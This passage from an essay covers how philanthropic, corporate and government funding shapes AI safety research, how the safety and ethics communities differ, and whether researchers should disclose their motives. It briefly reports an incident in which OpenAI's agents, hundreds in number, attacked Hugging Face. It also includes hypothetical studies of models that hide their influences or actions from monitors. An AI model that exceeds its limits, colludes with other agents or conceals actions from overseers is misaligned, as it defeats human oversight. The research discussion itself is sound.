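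Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

Other funders now plan around the funding they expect as well as the danger. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and that its successor is "betting that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". The new fund aims to create organisations that can absorb this money. For now, it will support work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where that work overlaps with AI. A specialist in nuclear war who wants one of its grants therefore has a reason to study AI in nuclear command systems, even if she considers that a minor part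 of the problem.

### The researchers who follow

When philanthropists began funding AI safety, universities offered few courses or qualifications in it. Campos and Schiff describe how funders paid for online courses, for forums where people share research without formal peer review, and for groups that train young researchers. One training programme, MATS, pairs candidates with experienced mentors for six months. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. The publicity around ChatGPT and the growth in jobs probably explain part of that rise.

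In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future, have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members bring its ideas to the companies, universities and policy organisations where they work.

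They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to behave ethically. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about doing the most good, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. The activities support one another. A forecast that powerful AI is near gives career advisers a reason to recommend safety work, and people who take that advice write papers that inform the next forecast.

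That loop could reinforce an error, since the student may count the adviser, the forum and the forecast as three separate reasons when all three come from the same few arguments. But people learn any specialised subject this way. Ahmed and colleagues describe what the community does and chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so we can't tell from their study whether AI safety is more closed than other fields, or whether the student would have chosen differently without the group.

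They also describe the loss of a large funder. In 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spread money through the community and then dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The community carried on, so its members' expectations evidently did not depend on that one donor, though other funders were still paying.

### Whether sympathetic funders are a problem

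Defenders of this history can reply that every field grows through funders who believe in it. Coefficient Giving cites the Rockefeller Foundation, whose investment in agricultural research led up to the Green Revolution and its large increase in food production. A foundation indifferent to hunger probably wouldn't have paid for that work. Critics of AI companies have sympathetic funders too. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) want more research on harms from AI in use, and in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* they acknowledge support from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

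The reply answers the complaint that a funder had a view, but it leaves two others unanswered. One is that a funder trying to prevent extinction may never learn whether a grant helped, whereas farmers could weigh their harvests and, as Campos and Schiff note, environmentalists can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions.

The remaining complaint is that funding is too concentrated. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and plan to give in 2026. If its guess of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is replaced with the funder's own figure of $351 million, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the total. If a funder that supplies most of a field's money misjudges a topic, researchers have few other places to apply.

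By the digest's estimates, Coefficient Giving's share falls to about 56% in 2026 because other funders plan to give much more. But those funders may not judge independently, since Coefficient Giving says it advises dozens of them. Their interests vary somewhat. For instance, Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, while the OpenAI Foundation's interests include AI's impact on young people.

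People who work for a funder can also disagree with its priorities. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Alexander Berger joined Coefficient Giving to work on global public health and was a bit sceptical of its interest in AI. He now runs the organisation, which spends more on AI safety than any other. The evidence may have persuaded him, or he may have gone along with the institution's commitments, and an outsider cannot tell which.

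### What companies study and leave out

Most AI safety researchers who work at companies depend on budgets that philanthropists don't control. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described how far AI research had moved to industry. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry produced 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, and its models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones, a rough sign of the gap in computing power. A majority of the researchers in the UCL survey objected to industry's role in setting priorities.

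Strauss and colleagues compared the influence of companies and universities by counting citations to 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and credit for papers with authors from several institutions was divided proportionally. The universities published more than twice as many papers, but the companies received 119,845 citations against the universities' 78,858. Google DeepMind alone received more citations than the four most-cited universities combined.

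The team then used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. These papers made up 16% of companies' output and 12% of universities'. Companies' most influential papers were about alignment and testing models, with most of the testing done before release. Universities dominated research on ethics and bias. The team searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find work on specific risks.

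| Risk or context | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, including hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The risks of AI in use are the subject of only 4% of companies' papers and 6% of universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude from the first figure that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but universities neglect them almost as much. The two groups differ more on individual subjects. Relative to their total output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about medicine and misinformation less than half as often. Commercial incentives may help explain this, because a company loses customers when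 its chatbot invents facts but may keep a customer who uses it to write convincing lies about a politician.

The counts are probably too low. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. The team also left out system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model, and could not count research that companies do not publish. Strauss and colleagues point to signs that Google DeepMind has been publishing less for competitive reasons. Companies may therefore be studying subjects that are missing from the table.

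They offer two explanations for the companies' choices. One is that detailed research on a product's harms could discourage buyers or help people sue its maker. The other is that alignment research grew out of concern about existential risk, where the model itself is the source of danger. The data do not show how much each contributes, partly because the same project can serve both commercial and safety goals. Training a model to follow human instructions might be a step towards controlling a superintelligence, and it also makes a better chatbot. Comparing companies with close ties to the AI safety community, such as Anthropic, with others, such as Meta, could help separate the two explanations. If their topics were similar, commercial incentives would be the likelier cause.

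Companies also influence what outsiders study, because they hold the records of how people use their systems. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages dependence has to rely on press reports of incidents or the few conversation logs that others have released. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of such records and accredited auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies that share them. This would let outsiders study questions that only employees can answer now.

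Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf go further in their introduction to the journal issue that published Ahmed and colleagues' study. They write that what people can say in mainstream computer science publications "appears to be constrained" by a small group of industrialists (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). The universities' many papers on bias suggest that the constraint is at most partial, though it may be tighter for subjects that need a company's data or computing power.

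### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

An incident can change a company's plans within weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. No outside funder could have ordered this. The company already knew that such systems might act outside their limits, but a documented attack gave its managers a reason to stop that forecasts had not. The pause was short, however, and the people involved did not necessarily take up a different kind of work.

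OpenAI brought in outsiders to investigate the attack. Smith reports that one of the two key organisations was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. Coefficient Giving's spending on a speculative danger had produced people who could examine a real case. This fits Karnofsky's argument that funding skilled people can be worthwhile even if their first projects fail. But this is only one success, and a fair test of the argument would have to include the grants that produced nothing useful.

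Another Open Philanthropy grant, $30 million to OpenAI, remains in dispute for the opposite reason. Campos and Schiff report that critics blame the grant for helping OpenAI speed up AI development, which in their view increased the danger the grant was supposed to reduce. Defenders say that OpenAI would soon have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which neither side can observe.

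### The UK's Alignment Project

One of the best-known public programmes supports work that companies and philanthropists already favour, although governments can also pay for research that companies have no reason to publish and philanthropists have overlooked. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the programme, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million, offering computing time and grants of up to £1 million each. Its partners included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund was worth about $20 million at the time, under 6% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

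The institute justified the programme by warning that highly capable systems could act in ways people cannot control. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, called alignment urgent and under-resourced, in other words important and neglected. He also told Palisade in an interview that the chance of extinction was about 50%. Ministers can defend the spending without sharing that estimate, because an AI system that ignores its instructions is also a security problem and a poor product. This makes alignment easier to justify to taxpayers than research that matters only if extinction is likely.

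When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who studies bias in hiring systems would have to look for public money elsewhere, however strong her evidence.

### How much choice is left

| | Philanthropic funder | AI company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Coefficient Giving | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
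| Grounds for its priorities | Importance, neglectedness and tractability | Product quality, competition and legal risk, alongside safety | Public security and a shortage of research |
| Who can press it to change | Its donors, and critics it chooses to hear | Customers, investors, courts and regulators | Ministers, parliament and voters |
| Work it is less likely to support | Topics it thinks other donors already cover | Public research that exposes it to lawsuits | Bias, which the institute has ruled out |

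Of the three, the philanthropic funder explains its reasons most fully in public, so a researcher who disagrees can at least see which estimate to challenge. The reasons in the company's column are partly outsiders' inferences from what companies publish. Only the government is accountable to people who never chose to deal with it, but research budgets rarely decide elections.

Funders and employers decide which topics come with a salary, though they seldom force anyone to take one up. How much this affects a researcher depends on her alternatives. A professor with a permanent post and a theoretical subject can ignore their preferences, but someone whose visa depends on finding a job this year cannot. Even a researcher with a permanent post has to please whoever owns a very large model if her work requires one.

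Within a funded area, researchers still make many important choices, such as which hypothesis to test and whether to publish a disappointing result. They can also describe the work they already wanted to do in the funder's terms, like the doctoral student who planned to fit his own interests into an ordinary-looking thesis. Some of the apparent shift towards a funder's priorities may therefore be a change in how researchers describe their work.

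Funders tend to choose applicants who already share their interests, so counting grants cannot show how much funders redirect people. A funder could measure this by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose 80% of the winners work on the funded topic three years later. If 75% of those who missed out do too, the grants mostly paid for work that people would have done anyway. If only 30% do, the funder's expectation determined the topic for about half of the winners, whatever reasons they give for choosing it.

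## How far the two motivations produce different research

If researchers who favour certainty and researchers who favour extremity choose different problems, their papers should differ. The best test would record researchers' motives and then compare what they publish, but no large study seems to have done this. Several teams have instead compared AI ethics with AI safety, which makes community a proxy for motive. This assumes that people in AI ethics mostly prioritise well-established harms and people in AI safety mostly prioritise extreme ones. The assumption is rough, since someone may have joined either community because it offered a job.

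### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller, whose study first appeared in December 2025, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442.

The keywords also determined each paper's label, a score from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety). A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics, and fewer than 10% were mixed. The authors were less divided than the papers, as 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set had a mixed record.

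Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together. Homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1%. Random pairing would give 50% if the two groups were the same size. The real network was also significantly more divided than networks in which the researchers kept every link but shuffled the group labels among the authors.

That comparison with shuffled labels exaggerates the divide, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create her links. Suppose two people write two papers on reward hacking together and nothing else. Both count as safety authors, so their link stays within the group, even if they teamed up only because they share an office. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in match, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if nobody chose partners by field. The labels also rule out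 a paper shared by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, since it would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. Any link between the groups therefore has to involve someone with a mixed record, and half of the authors studied have one.

The other headline result is that about 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results behind it count authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains, compared with 86.4% in the networks with shuffled labels. A few prolific people would therefore connect almost any two groups in this network, so their importance is weak evidence about ethics and safety in particular.

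The distances between researchers give better evidence of separation. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But such chains connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

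Keywords are a crude guide to what a paper is about. "Interpretability" and "explainability" were on the safety list and "transparency" was on the ethics list, so two papers about the same method could get opposite labels because their authors used different words. The study also left out preprints, journals and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears first. Researchers also write with their supervisors and nearby colleagues, so if a university's safety group is in computer science and its ethics group is in the law school, their members will rarely write together, whatever their motives.

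### What the papers are about

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers to see whether the two communities study different things. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and up to three of remedy. The table gives examples of their findings.

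| | Mostly AI ethics | Mostly AI safety | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Algorithms that manage workers, decisions nobody can appeal, data collected without consent | Tampering with an agent's rewards, self-improving systems, collusion between agents | Opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use |
| Remedies | Involving affected people in design, finding the sources of bias | Tracing circuits inside a model, monitoring its written reasoning | Learning human preferences, resisting attacks, explaining decisions |

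The first two columns are roughly what a preference for certainty and a preference for extremity would produce. But a topic can become more certain and still be studied by the same community. For example, collusion between agents was largely speculative when safety researchers took it up, but hundreds of agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The abstracts have also grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. The fields may be converging, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Some of the remaining difference may reflect what reviewers and employers like, because conference reviewers selected the ethics papers, while many of the safety papers came from laboratories' own lists.

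The assumption that AI safety research reflects an expectation of extreme impact is itself doubtful. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the earlier review by the same two researchers that supplied 383 of the safety papers, sorted the field's mainly peer-reviewed work into eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when some training labels are wrong. An engineer can work on that problem without any view about human extinction. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

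The review's method made this result more likely. Its search terms included every word beginning with "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning research, although papers also had to give safety as a motivation. The search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss existential risk most. The review therefore shows that a large amount of safety research is motivated by everyday failures, but it can't show what share of the whole field that research makes up.

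### The same concern in different hands

People who share a concern can also produce different research because their training differs. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. They trained a classifier to find sentences in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions that express an ethical or social concern, and inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications.

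| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these sentences from teams of computer scientists and engineers only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Share from teams that added social scientists or humanities scholars | 25.7% | 3.8% |

Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars still expressed these concerns more often, in an average of 20.9% of the sentences in their papers, compared with 7.8% for teams of computer scientists and engineers. These teams now account for so little of the total because they write a smaller share of all AI papers and because computer scientists have taken up social questions themselves.

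The classifier counts research on healthcare and hate speech as well as fairness and safety, so the study covers far more than AI ethics. Markus and colleagues point out that a computational social scientist who publishes mostly in computer science would count as a computer scientist, so the true decline may be smaller than the table shows.

Even so, the change in who does the research probably affects the research itself, since Bo and colleagues found that researchers who agree about a risk may still study it differently. If a system for reading medical scans seems to miss disease more often in poor patients, a computer scientist might compare its error rates for rich and poor patients, while a sociologist might also ask whether poor patients get scanned at all.

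### When both motives recommend the same project

People who want to prevent a catastrophe can also write papers that look like work on present harms. Andrew Critch and David Krueger explain in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems. Authors therefore tend to present it in terms of those more concrete problems. If so, a comparison of abstracts will miss some of the people motivated by extreme risks.

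Present systems can also provide evidence about problems that safety researchers first described in the abstract. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three problems from the original 2016 paper, found a deployed system that fitted each one, and asked what the original framework had failed to address.

A project can serve both motives only if it studies a failure that occurs in today's systems and also matters in far more advanced ones. For example, a language model might rank job applicants and write a reason for each decision. A researcher who studies hiring wants to know whether the model treats women fairly, while one who worries about losing control of advanced AI wants to know whether people can discover what drives a model's decisions when its stated reasons are false. Both can begin with interpretability research, which examines a model's internal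 workings.

In a hypothetical example, the two researchers run 10,000 applications through the model twice, changing only the applicant's gender. The decision changes in 300 cases, and the model's written reasons never mention gender. The researchers then test a method that looks inside the model for signs that gender influenced the decision, and it flags 270 of the 300 cases. After this result, they want different things.

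| | The hiring researcher | The researcher on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What she or he measures | How many women the employer wrongly rejects, before and after a repair | How many hidden influences the method fails to find |
| View of the 30 missed cases | Tolerable if the repair still works | The main result, since one missed aim could be enough for a disaster |
| Next experiment | The same test at other employers | The same test on a model trained to hide the influence |
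| Who should act on the result | Employers, regulators and rejected applicants | Developers deciding whether to trust a more capable model |

She might find that the applications reveal gender through the names of women's colleges and sports teams. Once the employer removes these clues, the number of changed decisions could fall from 300 to 60, giving her a result that helps people this year. He would learn little from that repair. He might train a copy of the model to conceal its use of gender and find that the method now flags only 120 of the 300 cases. That would worry him a great deal, but it would hardly matter to her unless employers had begun to use models that conceal things.

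Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar difference in the literature. AI ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while AI safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure.

A researcher who wants to stop a hiring model from discriminating may not need interpretability at all. She can already show that the model discriminates by changing the applicant's gender, so looking inside is worth her time only if it helps someone repair the model. A researcher who studies the same model to learn about much more capable systems has to believe that its failures resemble theirs. Maas and Stix write that the two communities may disagree about this. Some people regard the failures of current systems as small-scale versions of future ones, and others think the comparison is unwarranted.

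A project can also be useful to both researchers even if neither would choose it first. Suppose she estimates that a year on her favourite project would spare 1,000 people, and he estimates that a year on his would spare 1,600. A shared project would also take one person a year, and they value it at 700 and 900 respectively. Each would turn it down if working alone. If they do it together, each spends six months on it and has six months left for their favourite. She then gets 700 + 500 = 1,200 and he gets 900 + 800 = 1,700, so both do better than they would apart. They don't have to agree about how much the project is worth or why. But the gain disappears if coordinating takes up too much of the time they save, and collaborations between disciplines often start slowly.

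### Extreme risk from smaller harms

The motives would overlap much more if the harms studied in AI ethics could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that they could. She uses "decisive" risk for the usual picture, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden and irreversible disaster. In her alternative, "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

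Her list of smaller disruptions includes manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. The danger comes from the way they interact, so none of them need threaten civilisation alone. For example, misinformation might reduce trust in elections, job losses might make people angrier about the results, and a cyberattack on the banks might then set off a crisis that a distrusted government can't manage.

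A calculation with invented numbers shows why the combination could matter. Suppose the courts, the electoral system and the banks each have a 10% chance of failing in a severe crisis, and that these failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If AI raises each institution's chance of failing to 30%, the chance that all three fail rises to 2.7%. Tripling the individual risks therefore makes a joint failure 27 times as likely. If the failure of one institution also made the others more likely to fail, the risk would be higher still.

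On this view, a researcher who prioritizes the most extreme outcomes has a reason to study misinformation or surveillance even without expecting superintelligence. This researcher would still ask different questions from a colleague who studies the same subject because it already harms people. On misinformation, the colleague might count the people harmed by false medical advice, while the first researcher would ask whether misinformation weakens institutions, how close those institutions are to failing, and whether societies recover once the misinformation stops.

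These questions are much harder than counting victims, and Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of a critical threshold to other work. Without one, nobody can distinguish harms that are pushing society towards collapse from those that are bad but limited, and advocates of almost any cause could claim that theirs is existential. Societies have survived wars, depressions and long periods of distrust. Accumulative risk therefore gives people who prioritise extreme outcomes a reason to investigate present harms, but it doesn't show that every present harm deserves their priority, or that collapse from accumulated harms is any more certain than a decisive catastrophe.

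### Agreeing about action without agreeing about reasons

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the communities can deal with their differences:

- Radical confrontation: each side tries to discredit the other, for instance by calling its members malicious or their work trivial.
- Disengagement: researchers avoid the dispute and say they only want to get on with the technical work.
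- Compartmentalised coexistence: both sides attend the same conference but hold separate sessions, or one handles fairness and the other alignment without asking how the two interact.
- Critical bridging: they state where they disagree and work together on selected problems.

The two researchers with the hiring model are attempting critical bridging. If they only presented their separate papers in the same session, they would be coexisting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging, but they think confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful scholarship, because it can expose assumptions people would rather not examine.

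Maas and Stix based their proposal for such cooperation on the "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept from constitutional law. It suits cases in which a practical problem is urgent and the parties are unlikely to settle their theoretical differences soon. One precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could accept without agreeing on where human rights come from.

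Maas and Stix apply the idea to AI policy. Someone worried about companies manipulating consumers and someone worried that a future regime could fix its values in place forever can both support limits on AI systems that shape what people believe. Military AI is another example, and campaigners from both sides had already worked together on it. Maas and Stix also think a united community has more influence. They cite the scientists who agreed on concrete goals in opposing missile defences and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. But the scientists' unity was only one of many influences on that treaty, and Maas and Stix chose their historical cases as illustrations rather than as a test.

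They acknowledge that such an agreement may break down when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", the agreement may be impossible to carry out.

The last problem can easily arise in research. The hiring researcher and her colleague could both sign a statement in favour of transparency and then spend years on unrelated projects. Agreeing to test one method on the same 10,000 applications would commit them to a specific task, but they would still disagree about what should happen after the test.

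### Money and emphasis

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna thought that the two kinds of work competed little for resources. She argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were particularly interested in advanced AI and would probably not have paid for safety work that applied only to current systems. She thought the field was still too small to draw many people away from other work. She also thought that people's motives already led them to different topics, with those who care most about social justice more likely to study algorithmic bias and those who care most about the long-term future more likely to study superintelligence.

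She did see a conflict over media attention, but she was willing to concede it to the other side. She thought coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that she would have been happy for journalists to drop superintelligence and write only about today's systems. For researchers, she recommended more work on interpretability and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. She wanted people to study both in current systems while asking whether the methods would also work on more advanced ones.

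Her argument about talent has weakened the most, since the field now has enough money to attract people who would otherwise have done something else. Her argument about funding, like the distraction claim, depends on what each funder would otherwise have paid for. *Your AI Safety Focus Is Downstream of Your AGI Timeline*, a LessWrong post, assumes the opposite, that safety research is short of money and people, and concludes that existential risks should come before harms such as biased hiring.

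One objection to shared projects is that they can conceal a conflict over money and emphasis. Suppose a funder pays for ten joint studies like the one on the hiring model, and in each a researcher spends six months on the shared test and six on a follow-up. If the funder cares most about extreme risks, it may choose the experiment on concealment as the follow-up every time. Researchers would then spend 60 months on shared tests, 60 on concealment and none on other employers or rejected applicants. Every study would count as joint work between ethics and safety, but all the follow-up money, which was the part in dispute, would go to safety research. A funder that cared only about present harms could likewise put all of that money into studying other employers or rejected applicants.

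Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard the divide as partly a competition for money and attention, but they classified titles and abstracts rather than budgets, and a map of topics would not reveal that competition. They also set aside cases where the two sides' goals are incompatible, which they acknowledge could make them underestimate the value of confrontation. They warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities.

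The objection holds when one side controls a single budget that pays for both follow-ups, or when a joint project replaces work that one side would otherwise have done. For example, if the hiring researcher gives up an audit of five employers to join the shared test, and the follow-up then goes to her colleague, her cause is worse off even though the project succeeded. The objection fails when each side has its own funder and both pay for the shared test because it is cheaper than two separate ones. Each researcher then keeps the money for her or his own follow-up.

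## Whether researchers should state their motives openly

The hiring researcher gave up an audit of five employers to join the shared test, and the follow-up money then went to her colleague. She might have refused to join if he had first told her that he and his funder cared mainly about models that hide things. Researchers could prevent such surprises by stating why they chose a project and what effects they expect it to have, though they also have reasons to keep quiet.

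Prunkl and Whittlestone end their paper with three recommendations for people who study AI's effects on society:

- Be specific about what "near-term" or "long-term" means, and above all whether it describes the AI system or its effects.
- State the assumptions and beliefs behind projects and priorities.
- Try to understand the motivations of people who have other priorities. Conferences, workshops and journals could give researchers a place to debate them.

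They praise Dafoe for stating that his agenda focuses on extreme risks, but add that he could have explained why. Their other example is a project by Edward Parson and colleagues, who said they studied AI's intermediate impacts because their expertise was most relevant there and other people were paying less attention. Readers probably couldn't have guessed either reason from the topic alone.

### What readers could learn

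Stating motives openly can show whether a dispute is about facts or values. Suppose a statistician and a lawyer both put problem A, the harm from systems already in use, ahead of problem B, the unlikely catastrophe. The statistician thinks the catastrophe has only a 0.2% chance of happening. With the figures used earlier, one more researcher would spare 320 people by working on B, compared with 1,000 on A. The lawyer accepts a probability of 1%, which raises the figure for B to 1,600 people, but she gives four times as much weight to each person AI harms now.

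The statistician's and the lawyer's papers might look the same, but the two should react differently to new evidence. If the evidence raises the probability to 2%, B is worth 3,200 people and the statistician should switch to B. The lawyer should stay with A, because it is worth 4,000 to her. To win them both over to B, a colleague would need to give the statistician a better forecast and the lawyer a moral argument. Etzioni and his critics might have had a shorter argument in 2016 if they had stated which of their beliefs differed.

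Stated assumptions are also easier to correct. Unless the statistician publishes his 0.2% figure along with his choice of topic, readers won't know to ask where it came from.

Listing researchers' motives as well as their topics could show which concerns are neglected. For example, misinformation might look like a crowded subject even if everyone studying it cared about individual victims and nobody cared about the risk of a wider collapse.

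Statements written in advance would also help establish responsibility. Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock, who argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets people disown the foreseeable results of their decisions. A dated statement would let others check what a team had expected, but it would also give the team a reason to leave out anything that might embarrass it later.

Philosophers of science have made a wider case for disclosing values. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Heather Douglas argues that scientists need value judgements to decide when evidence is strong enough, because they may be wrong and some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the researcher studying hiring finds a small gap between men and women that could be due to chance. If she reports bias that does not exist, the employer pays for a needless repair, and if she overlooks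 real bias, women keep losing jobs. How sure she should be before reporting bias depends on how she weighs those two mistakes. But she may not report bias merely because she dislikes the employer, since values cannot replace evidence.

Douglas gives values a more direct role in choosing a project, where a moral concern can be a good reason in itself. A researcher who states such a concern is therefore not admitting to bias. In his 2017 book *A Tapestry of Values*, Kevin Elliott treats openness as one condition for values to influence science properly, because it lets other people see and challenge that influence.

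### A model statement

An invented team that studies AI agents might write:

> We are testing whether monitoring software can catch AI agents that hide unauthorised actions from their operators. We think there is about a 3% chance that by 2040 agents nobody can stop will kill a million people, and we would not be surprised if the true figure were 0.3% or 10%. Reliable detection might cut that chance by a hundredth. AI agents have already attacked a real company during a test, but none has tried to gain lasting control, so the 3% is our judgement and not a rate from past cases. We count a death in 2040 the same as a death today, and our case does not depend on future generations. Two of us also had the right training, and a grant was available. We would move to another problem if ordinary security logs caught 99% of hidden actions in our tests, or if more capable agents were no better at hiding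 their actions than today's.

On the team's main estimate, a reliable method would save 300 lives on average, by cutting a 3% chance of a million deaths by a hundredth. A reader who puts the chance at 0.3% would get 30 lives, and one who puts it at 10% would get 1,000. Readers can also see that the team offers no evidence that detection would cut the chance by a hundredth, a figure that affects the result as much as the 3% does.

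The sentence about training and the grant is included because expected impact is rarely the only reason for choosing a project. The last sentence commits the team to something others can check. A promise to reconsider "if the evidence changes" would be safer for the team but useless to others because they could not check it.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Researchers may not know their own motives. Someone who was offered only one job may come to believe the work is important and give that as her reason for taking it. Her stated reason could still be useful as an argument, since the probability of a catastrophe does not depend on why she took the job. But it would be a poor guide to what she will do next, because if new evidence undermined it, she might find another reason to stay.

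Researchers who compete for money also have a reason to exaggerate. In 2017 Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer published interviews with about 50 senior academics at a British and an Australian university, who had to describe the future impact of their work in grant applications. Interviewees spoke of sensationalising and embellishing their claims to compete. Once exaggeration becomes normal, honest applicants are at a disadvantage because funders discount their claims too. If a funder assumes that everyone inflates their estimates fivefold, it will read an honest estimate of 1% as 0.2%.

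Even an accurate statement of motives can reduce trust. The philosopher Stephen John argued in a 2018 paper that many people have a false picture of how science works, so openness can make them distrust good scientists who don't fit it. For example, someone who thinks scientists should have no values might dismiss the hiring researcher's audit after reading that she cares about discrimination, even if her method is sound.

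Stating a motive can lead other researchers to place the writer in a camp. A reviewer who regards talk of AI killing a million people as a distraction may stop reading the invented team's paper at the second sentence. A reviewer from AI safety might be just as impatient with a paper that opens with social justice. The risk is greatest for people without secure jobs, such as the doctoral student who planned to hide his real interests behind an ordinary thesis title.

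Some researchers already adjust what they say about impact to suit their audience. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) cite a study by Rubambiza and colleagues of computing researchers who cared a good deal about the effects of their work on society, but who compromised on that aim or played it down to satisfy collaborators, funders and reviewers.

Another objection is that readers should judge research on its results. An author's motives don't affect whether a proof is valid or whether a detection method catches hidden actions, which is a good reason to withhold them from reviewers who are checking whether a paper is correct. But this doesn't help a funder who must choose between two projects before either has results, or a student deciding which problem to work on for five years.

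Requiring researchers to state their motives might also make a field more uniform. Kitcher's community of fame-seekers did well because some members worked on an unpopular method for selfish reasons. If they had to defend that choice by its expected benefit to the world, some might switch to the popular method because it is easier to justify.

### The NeurIPS requirement

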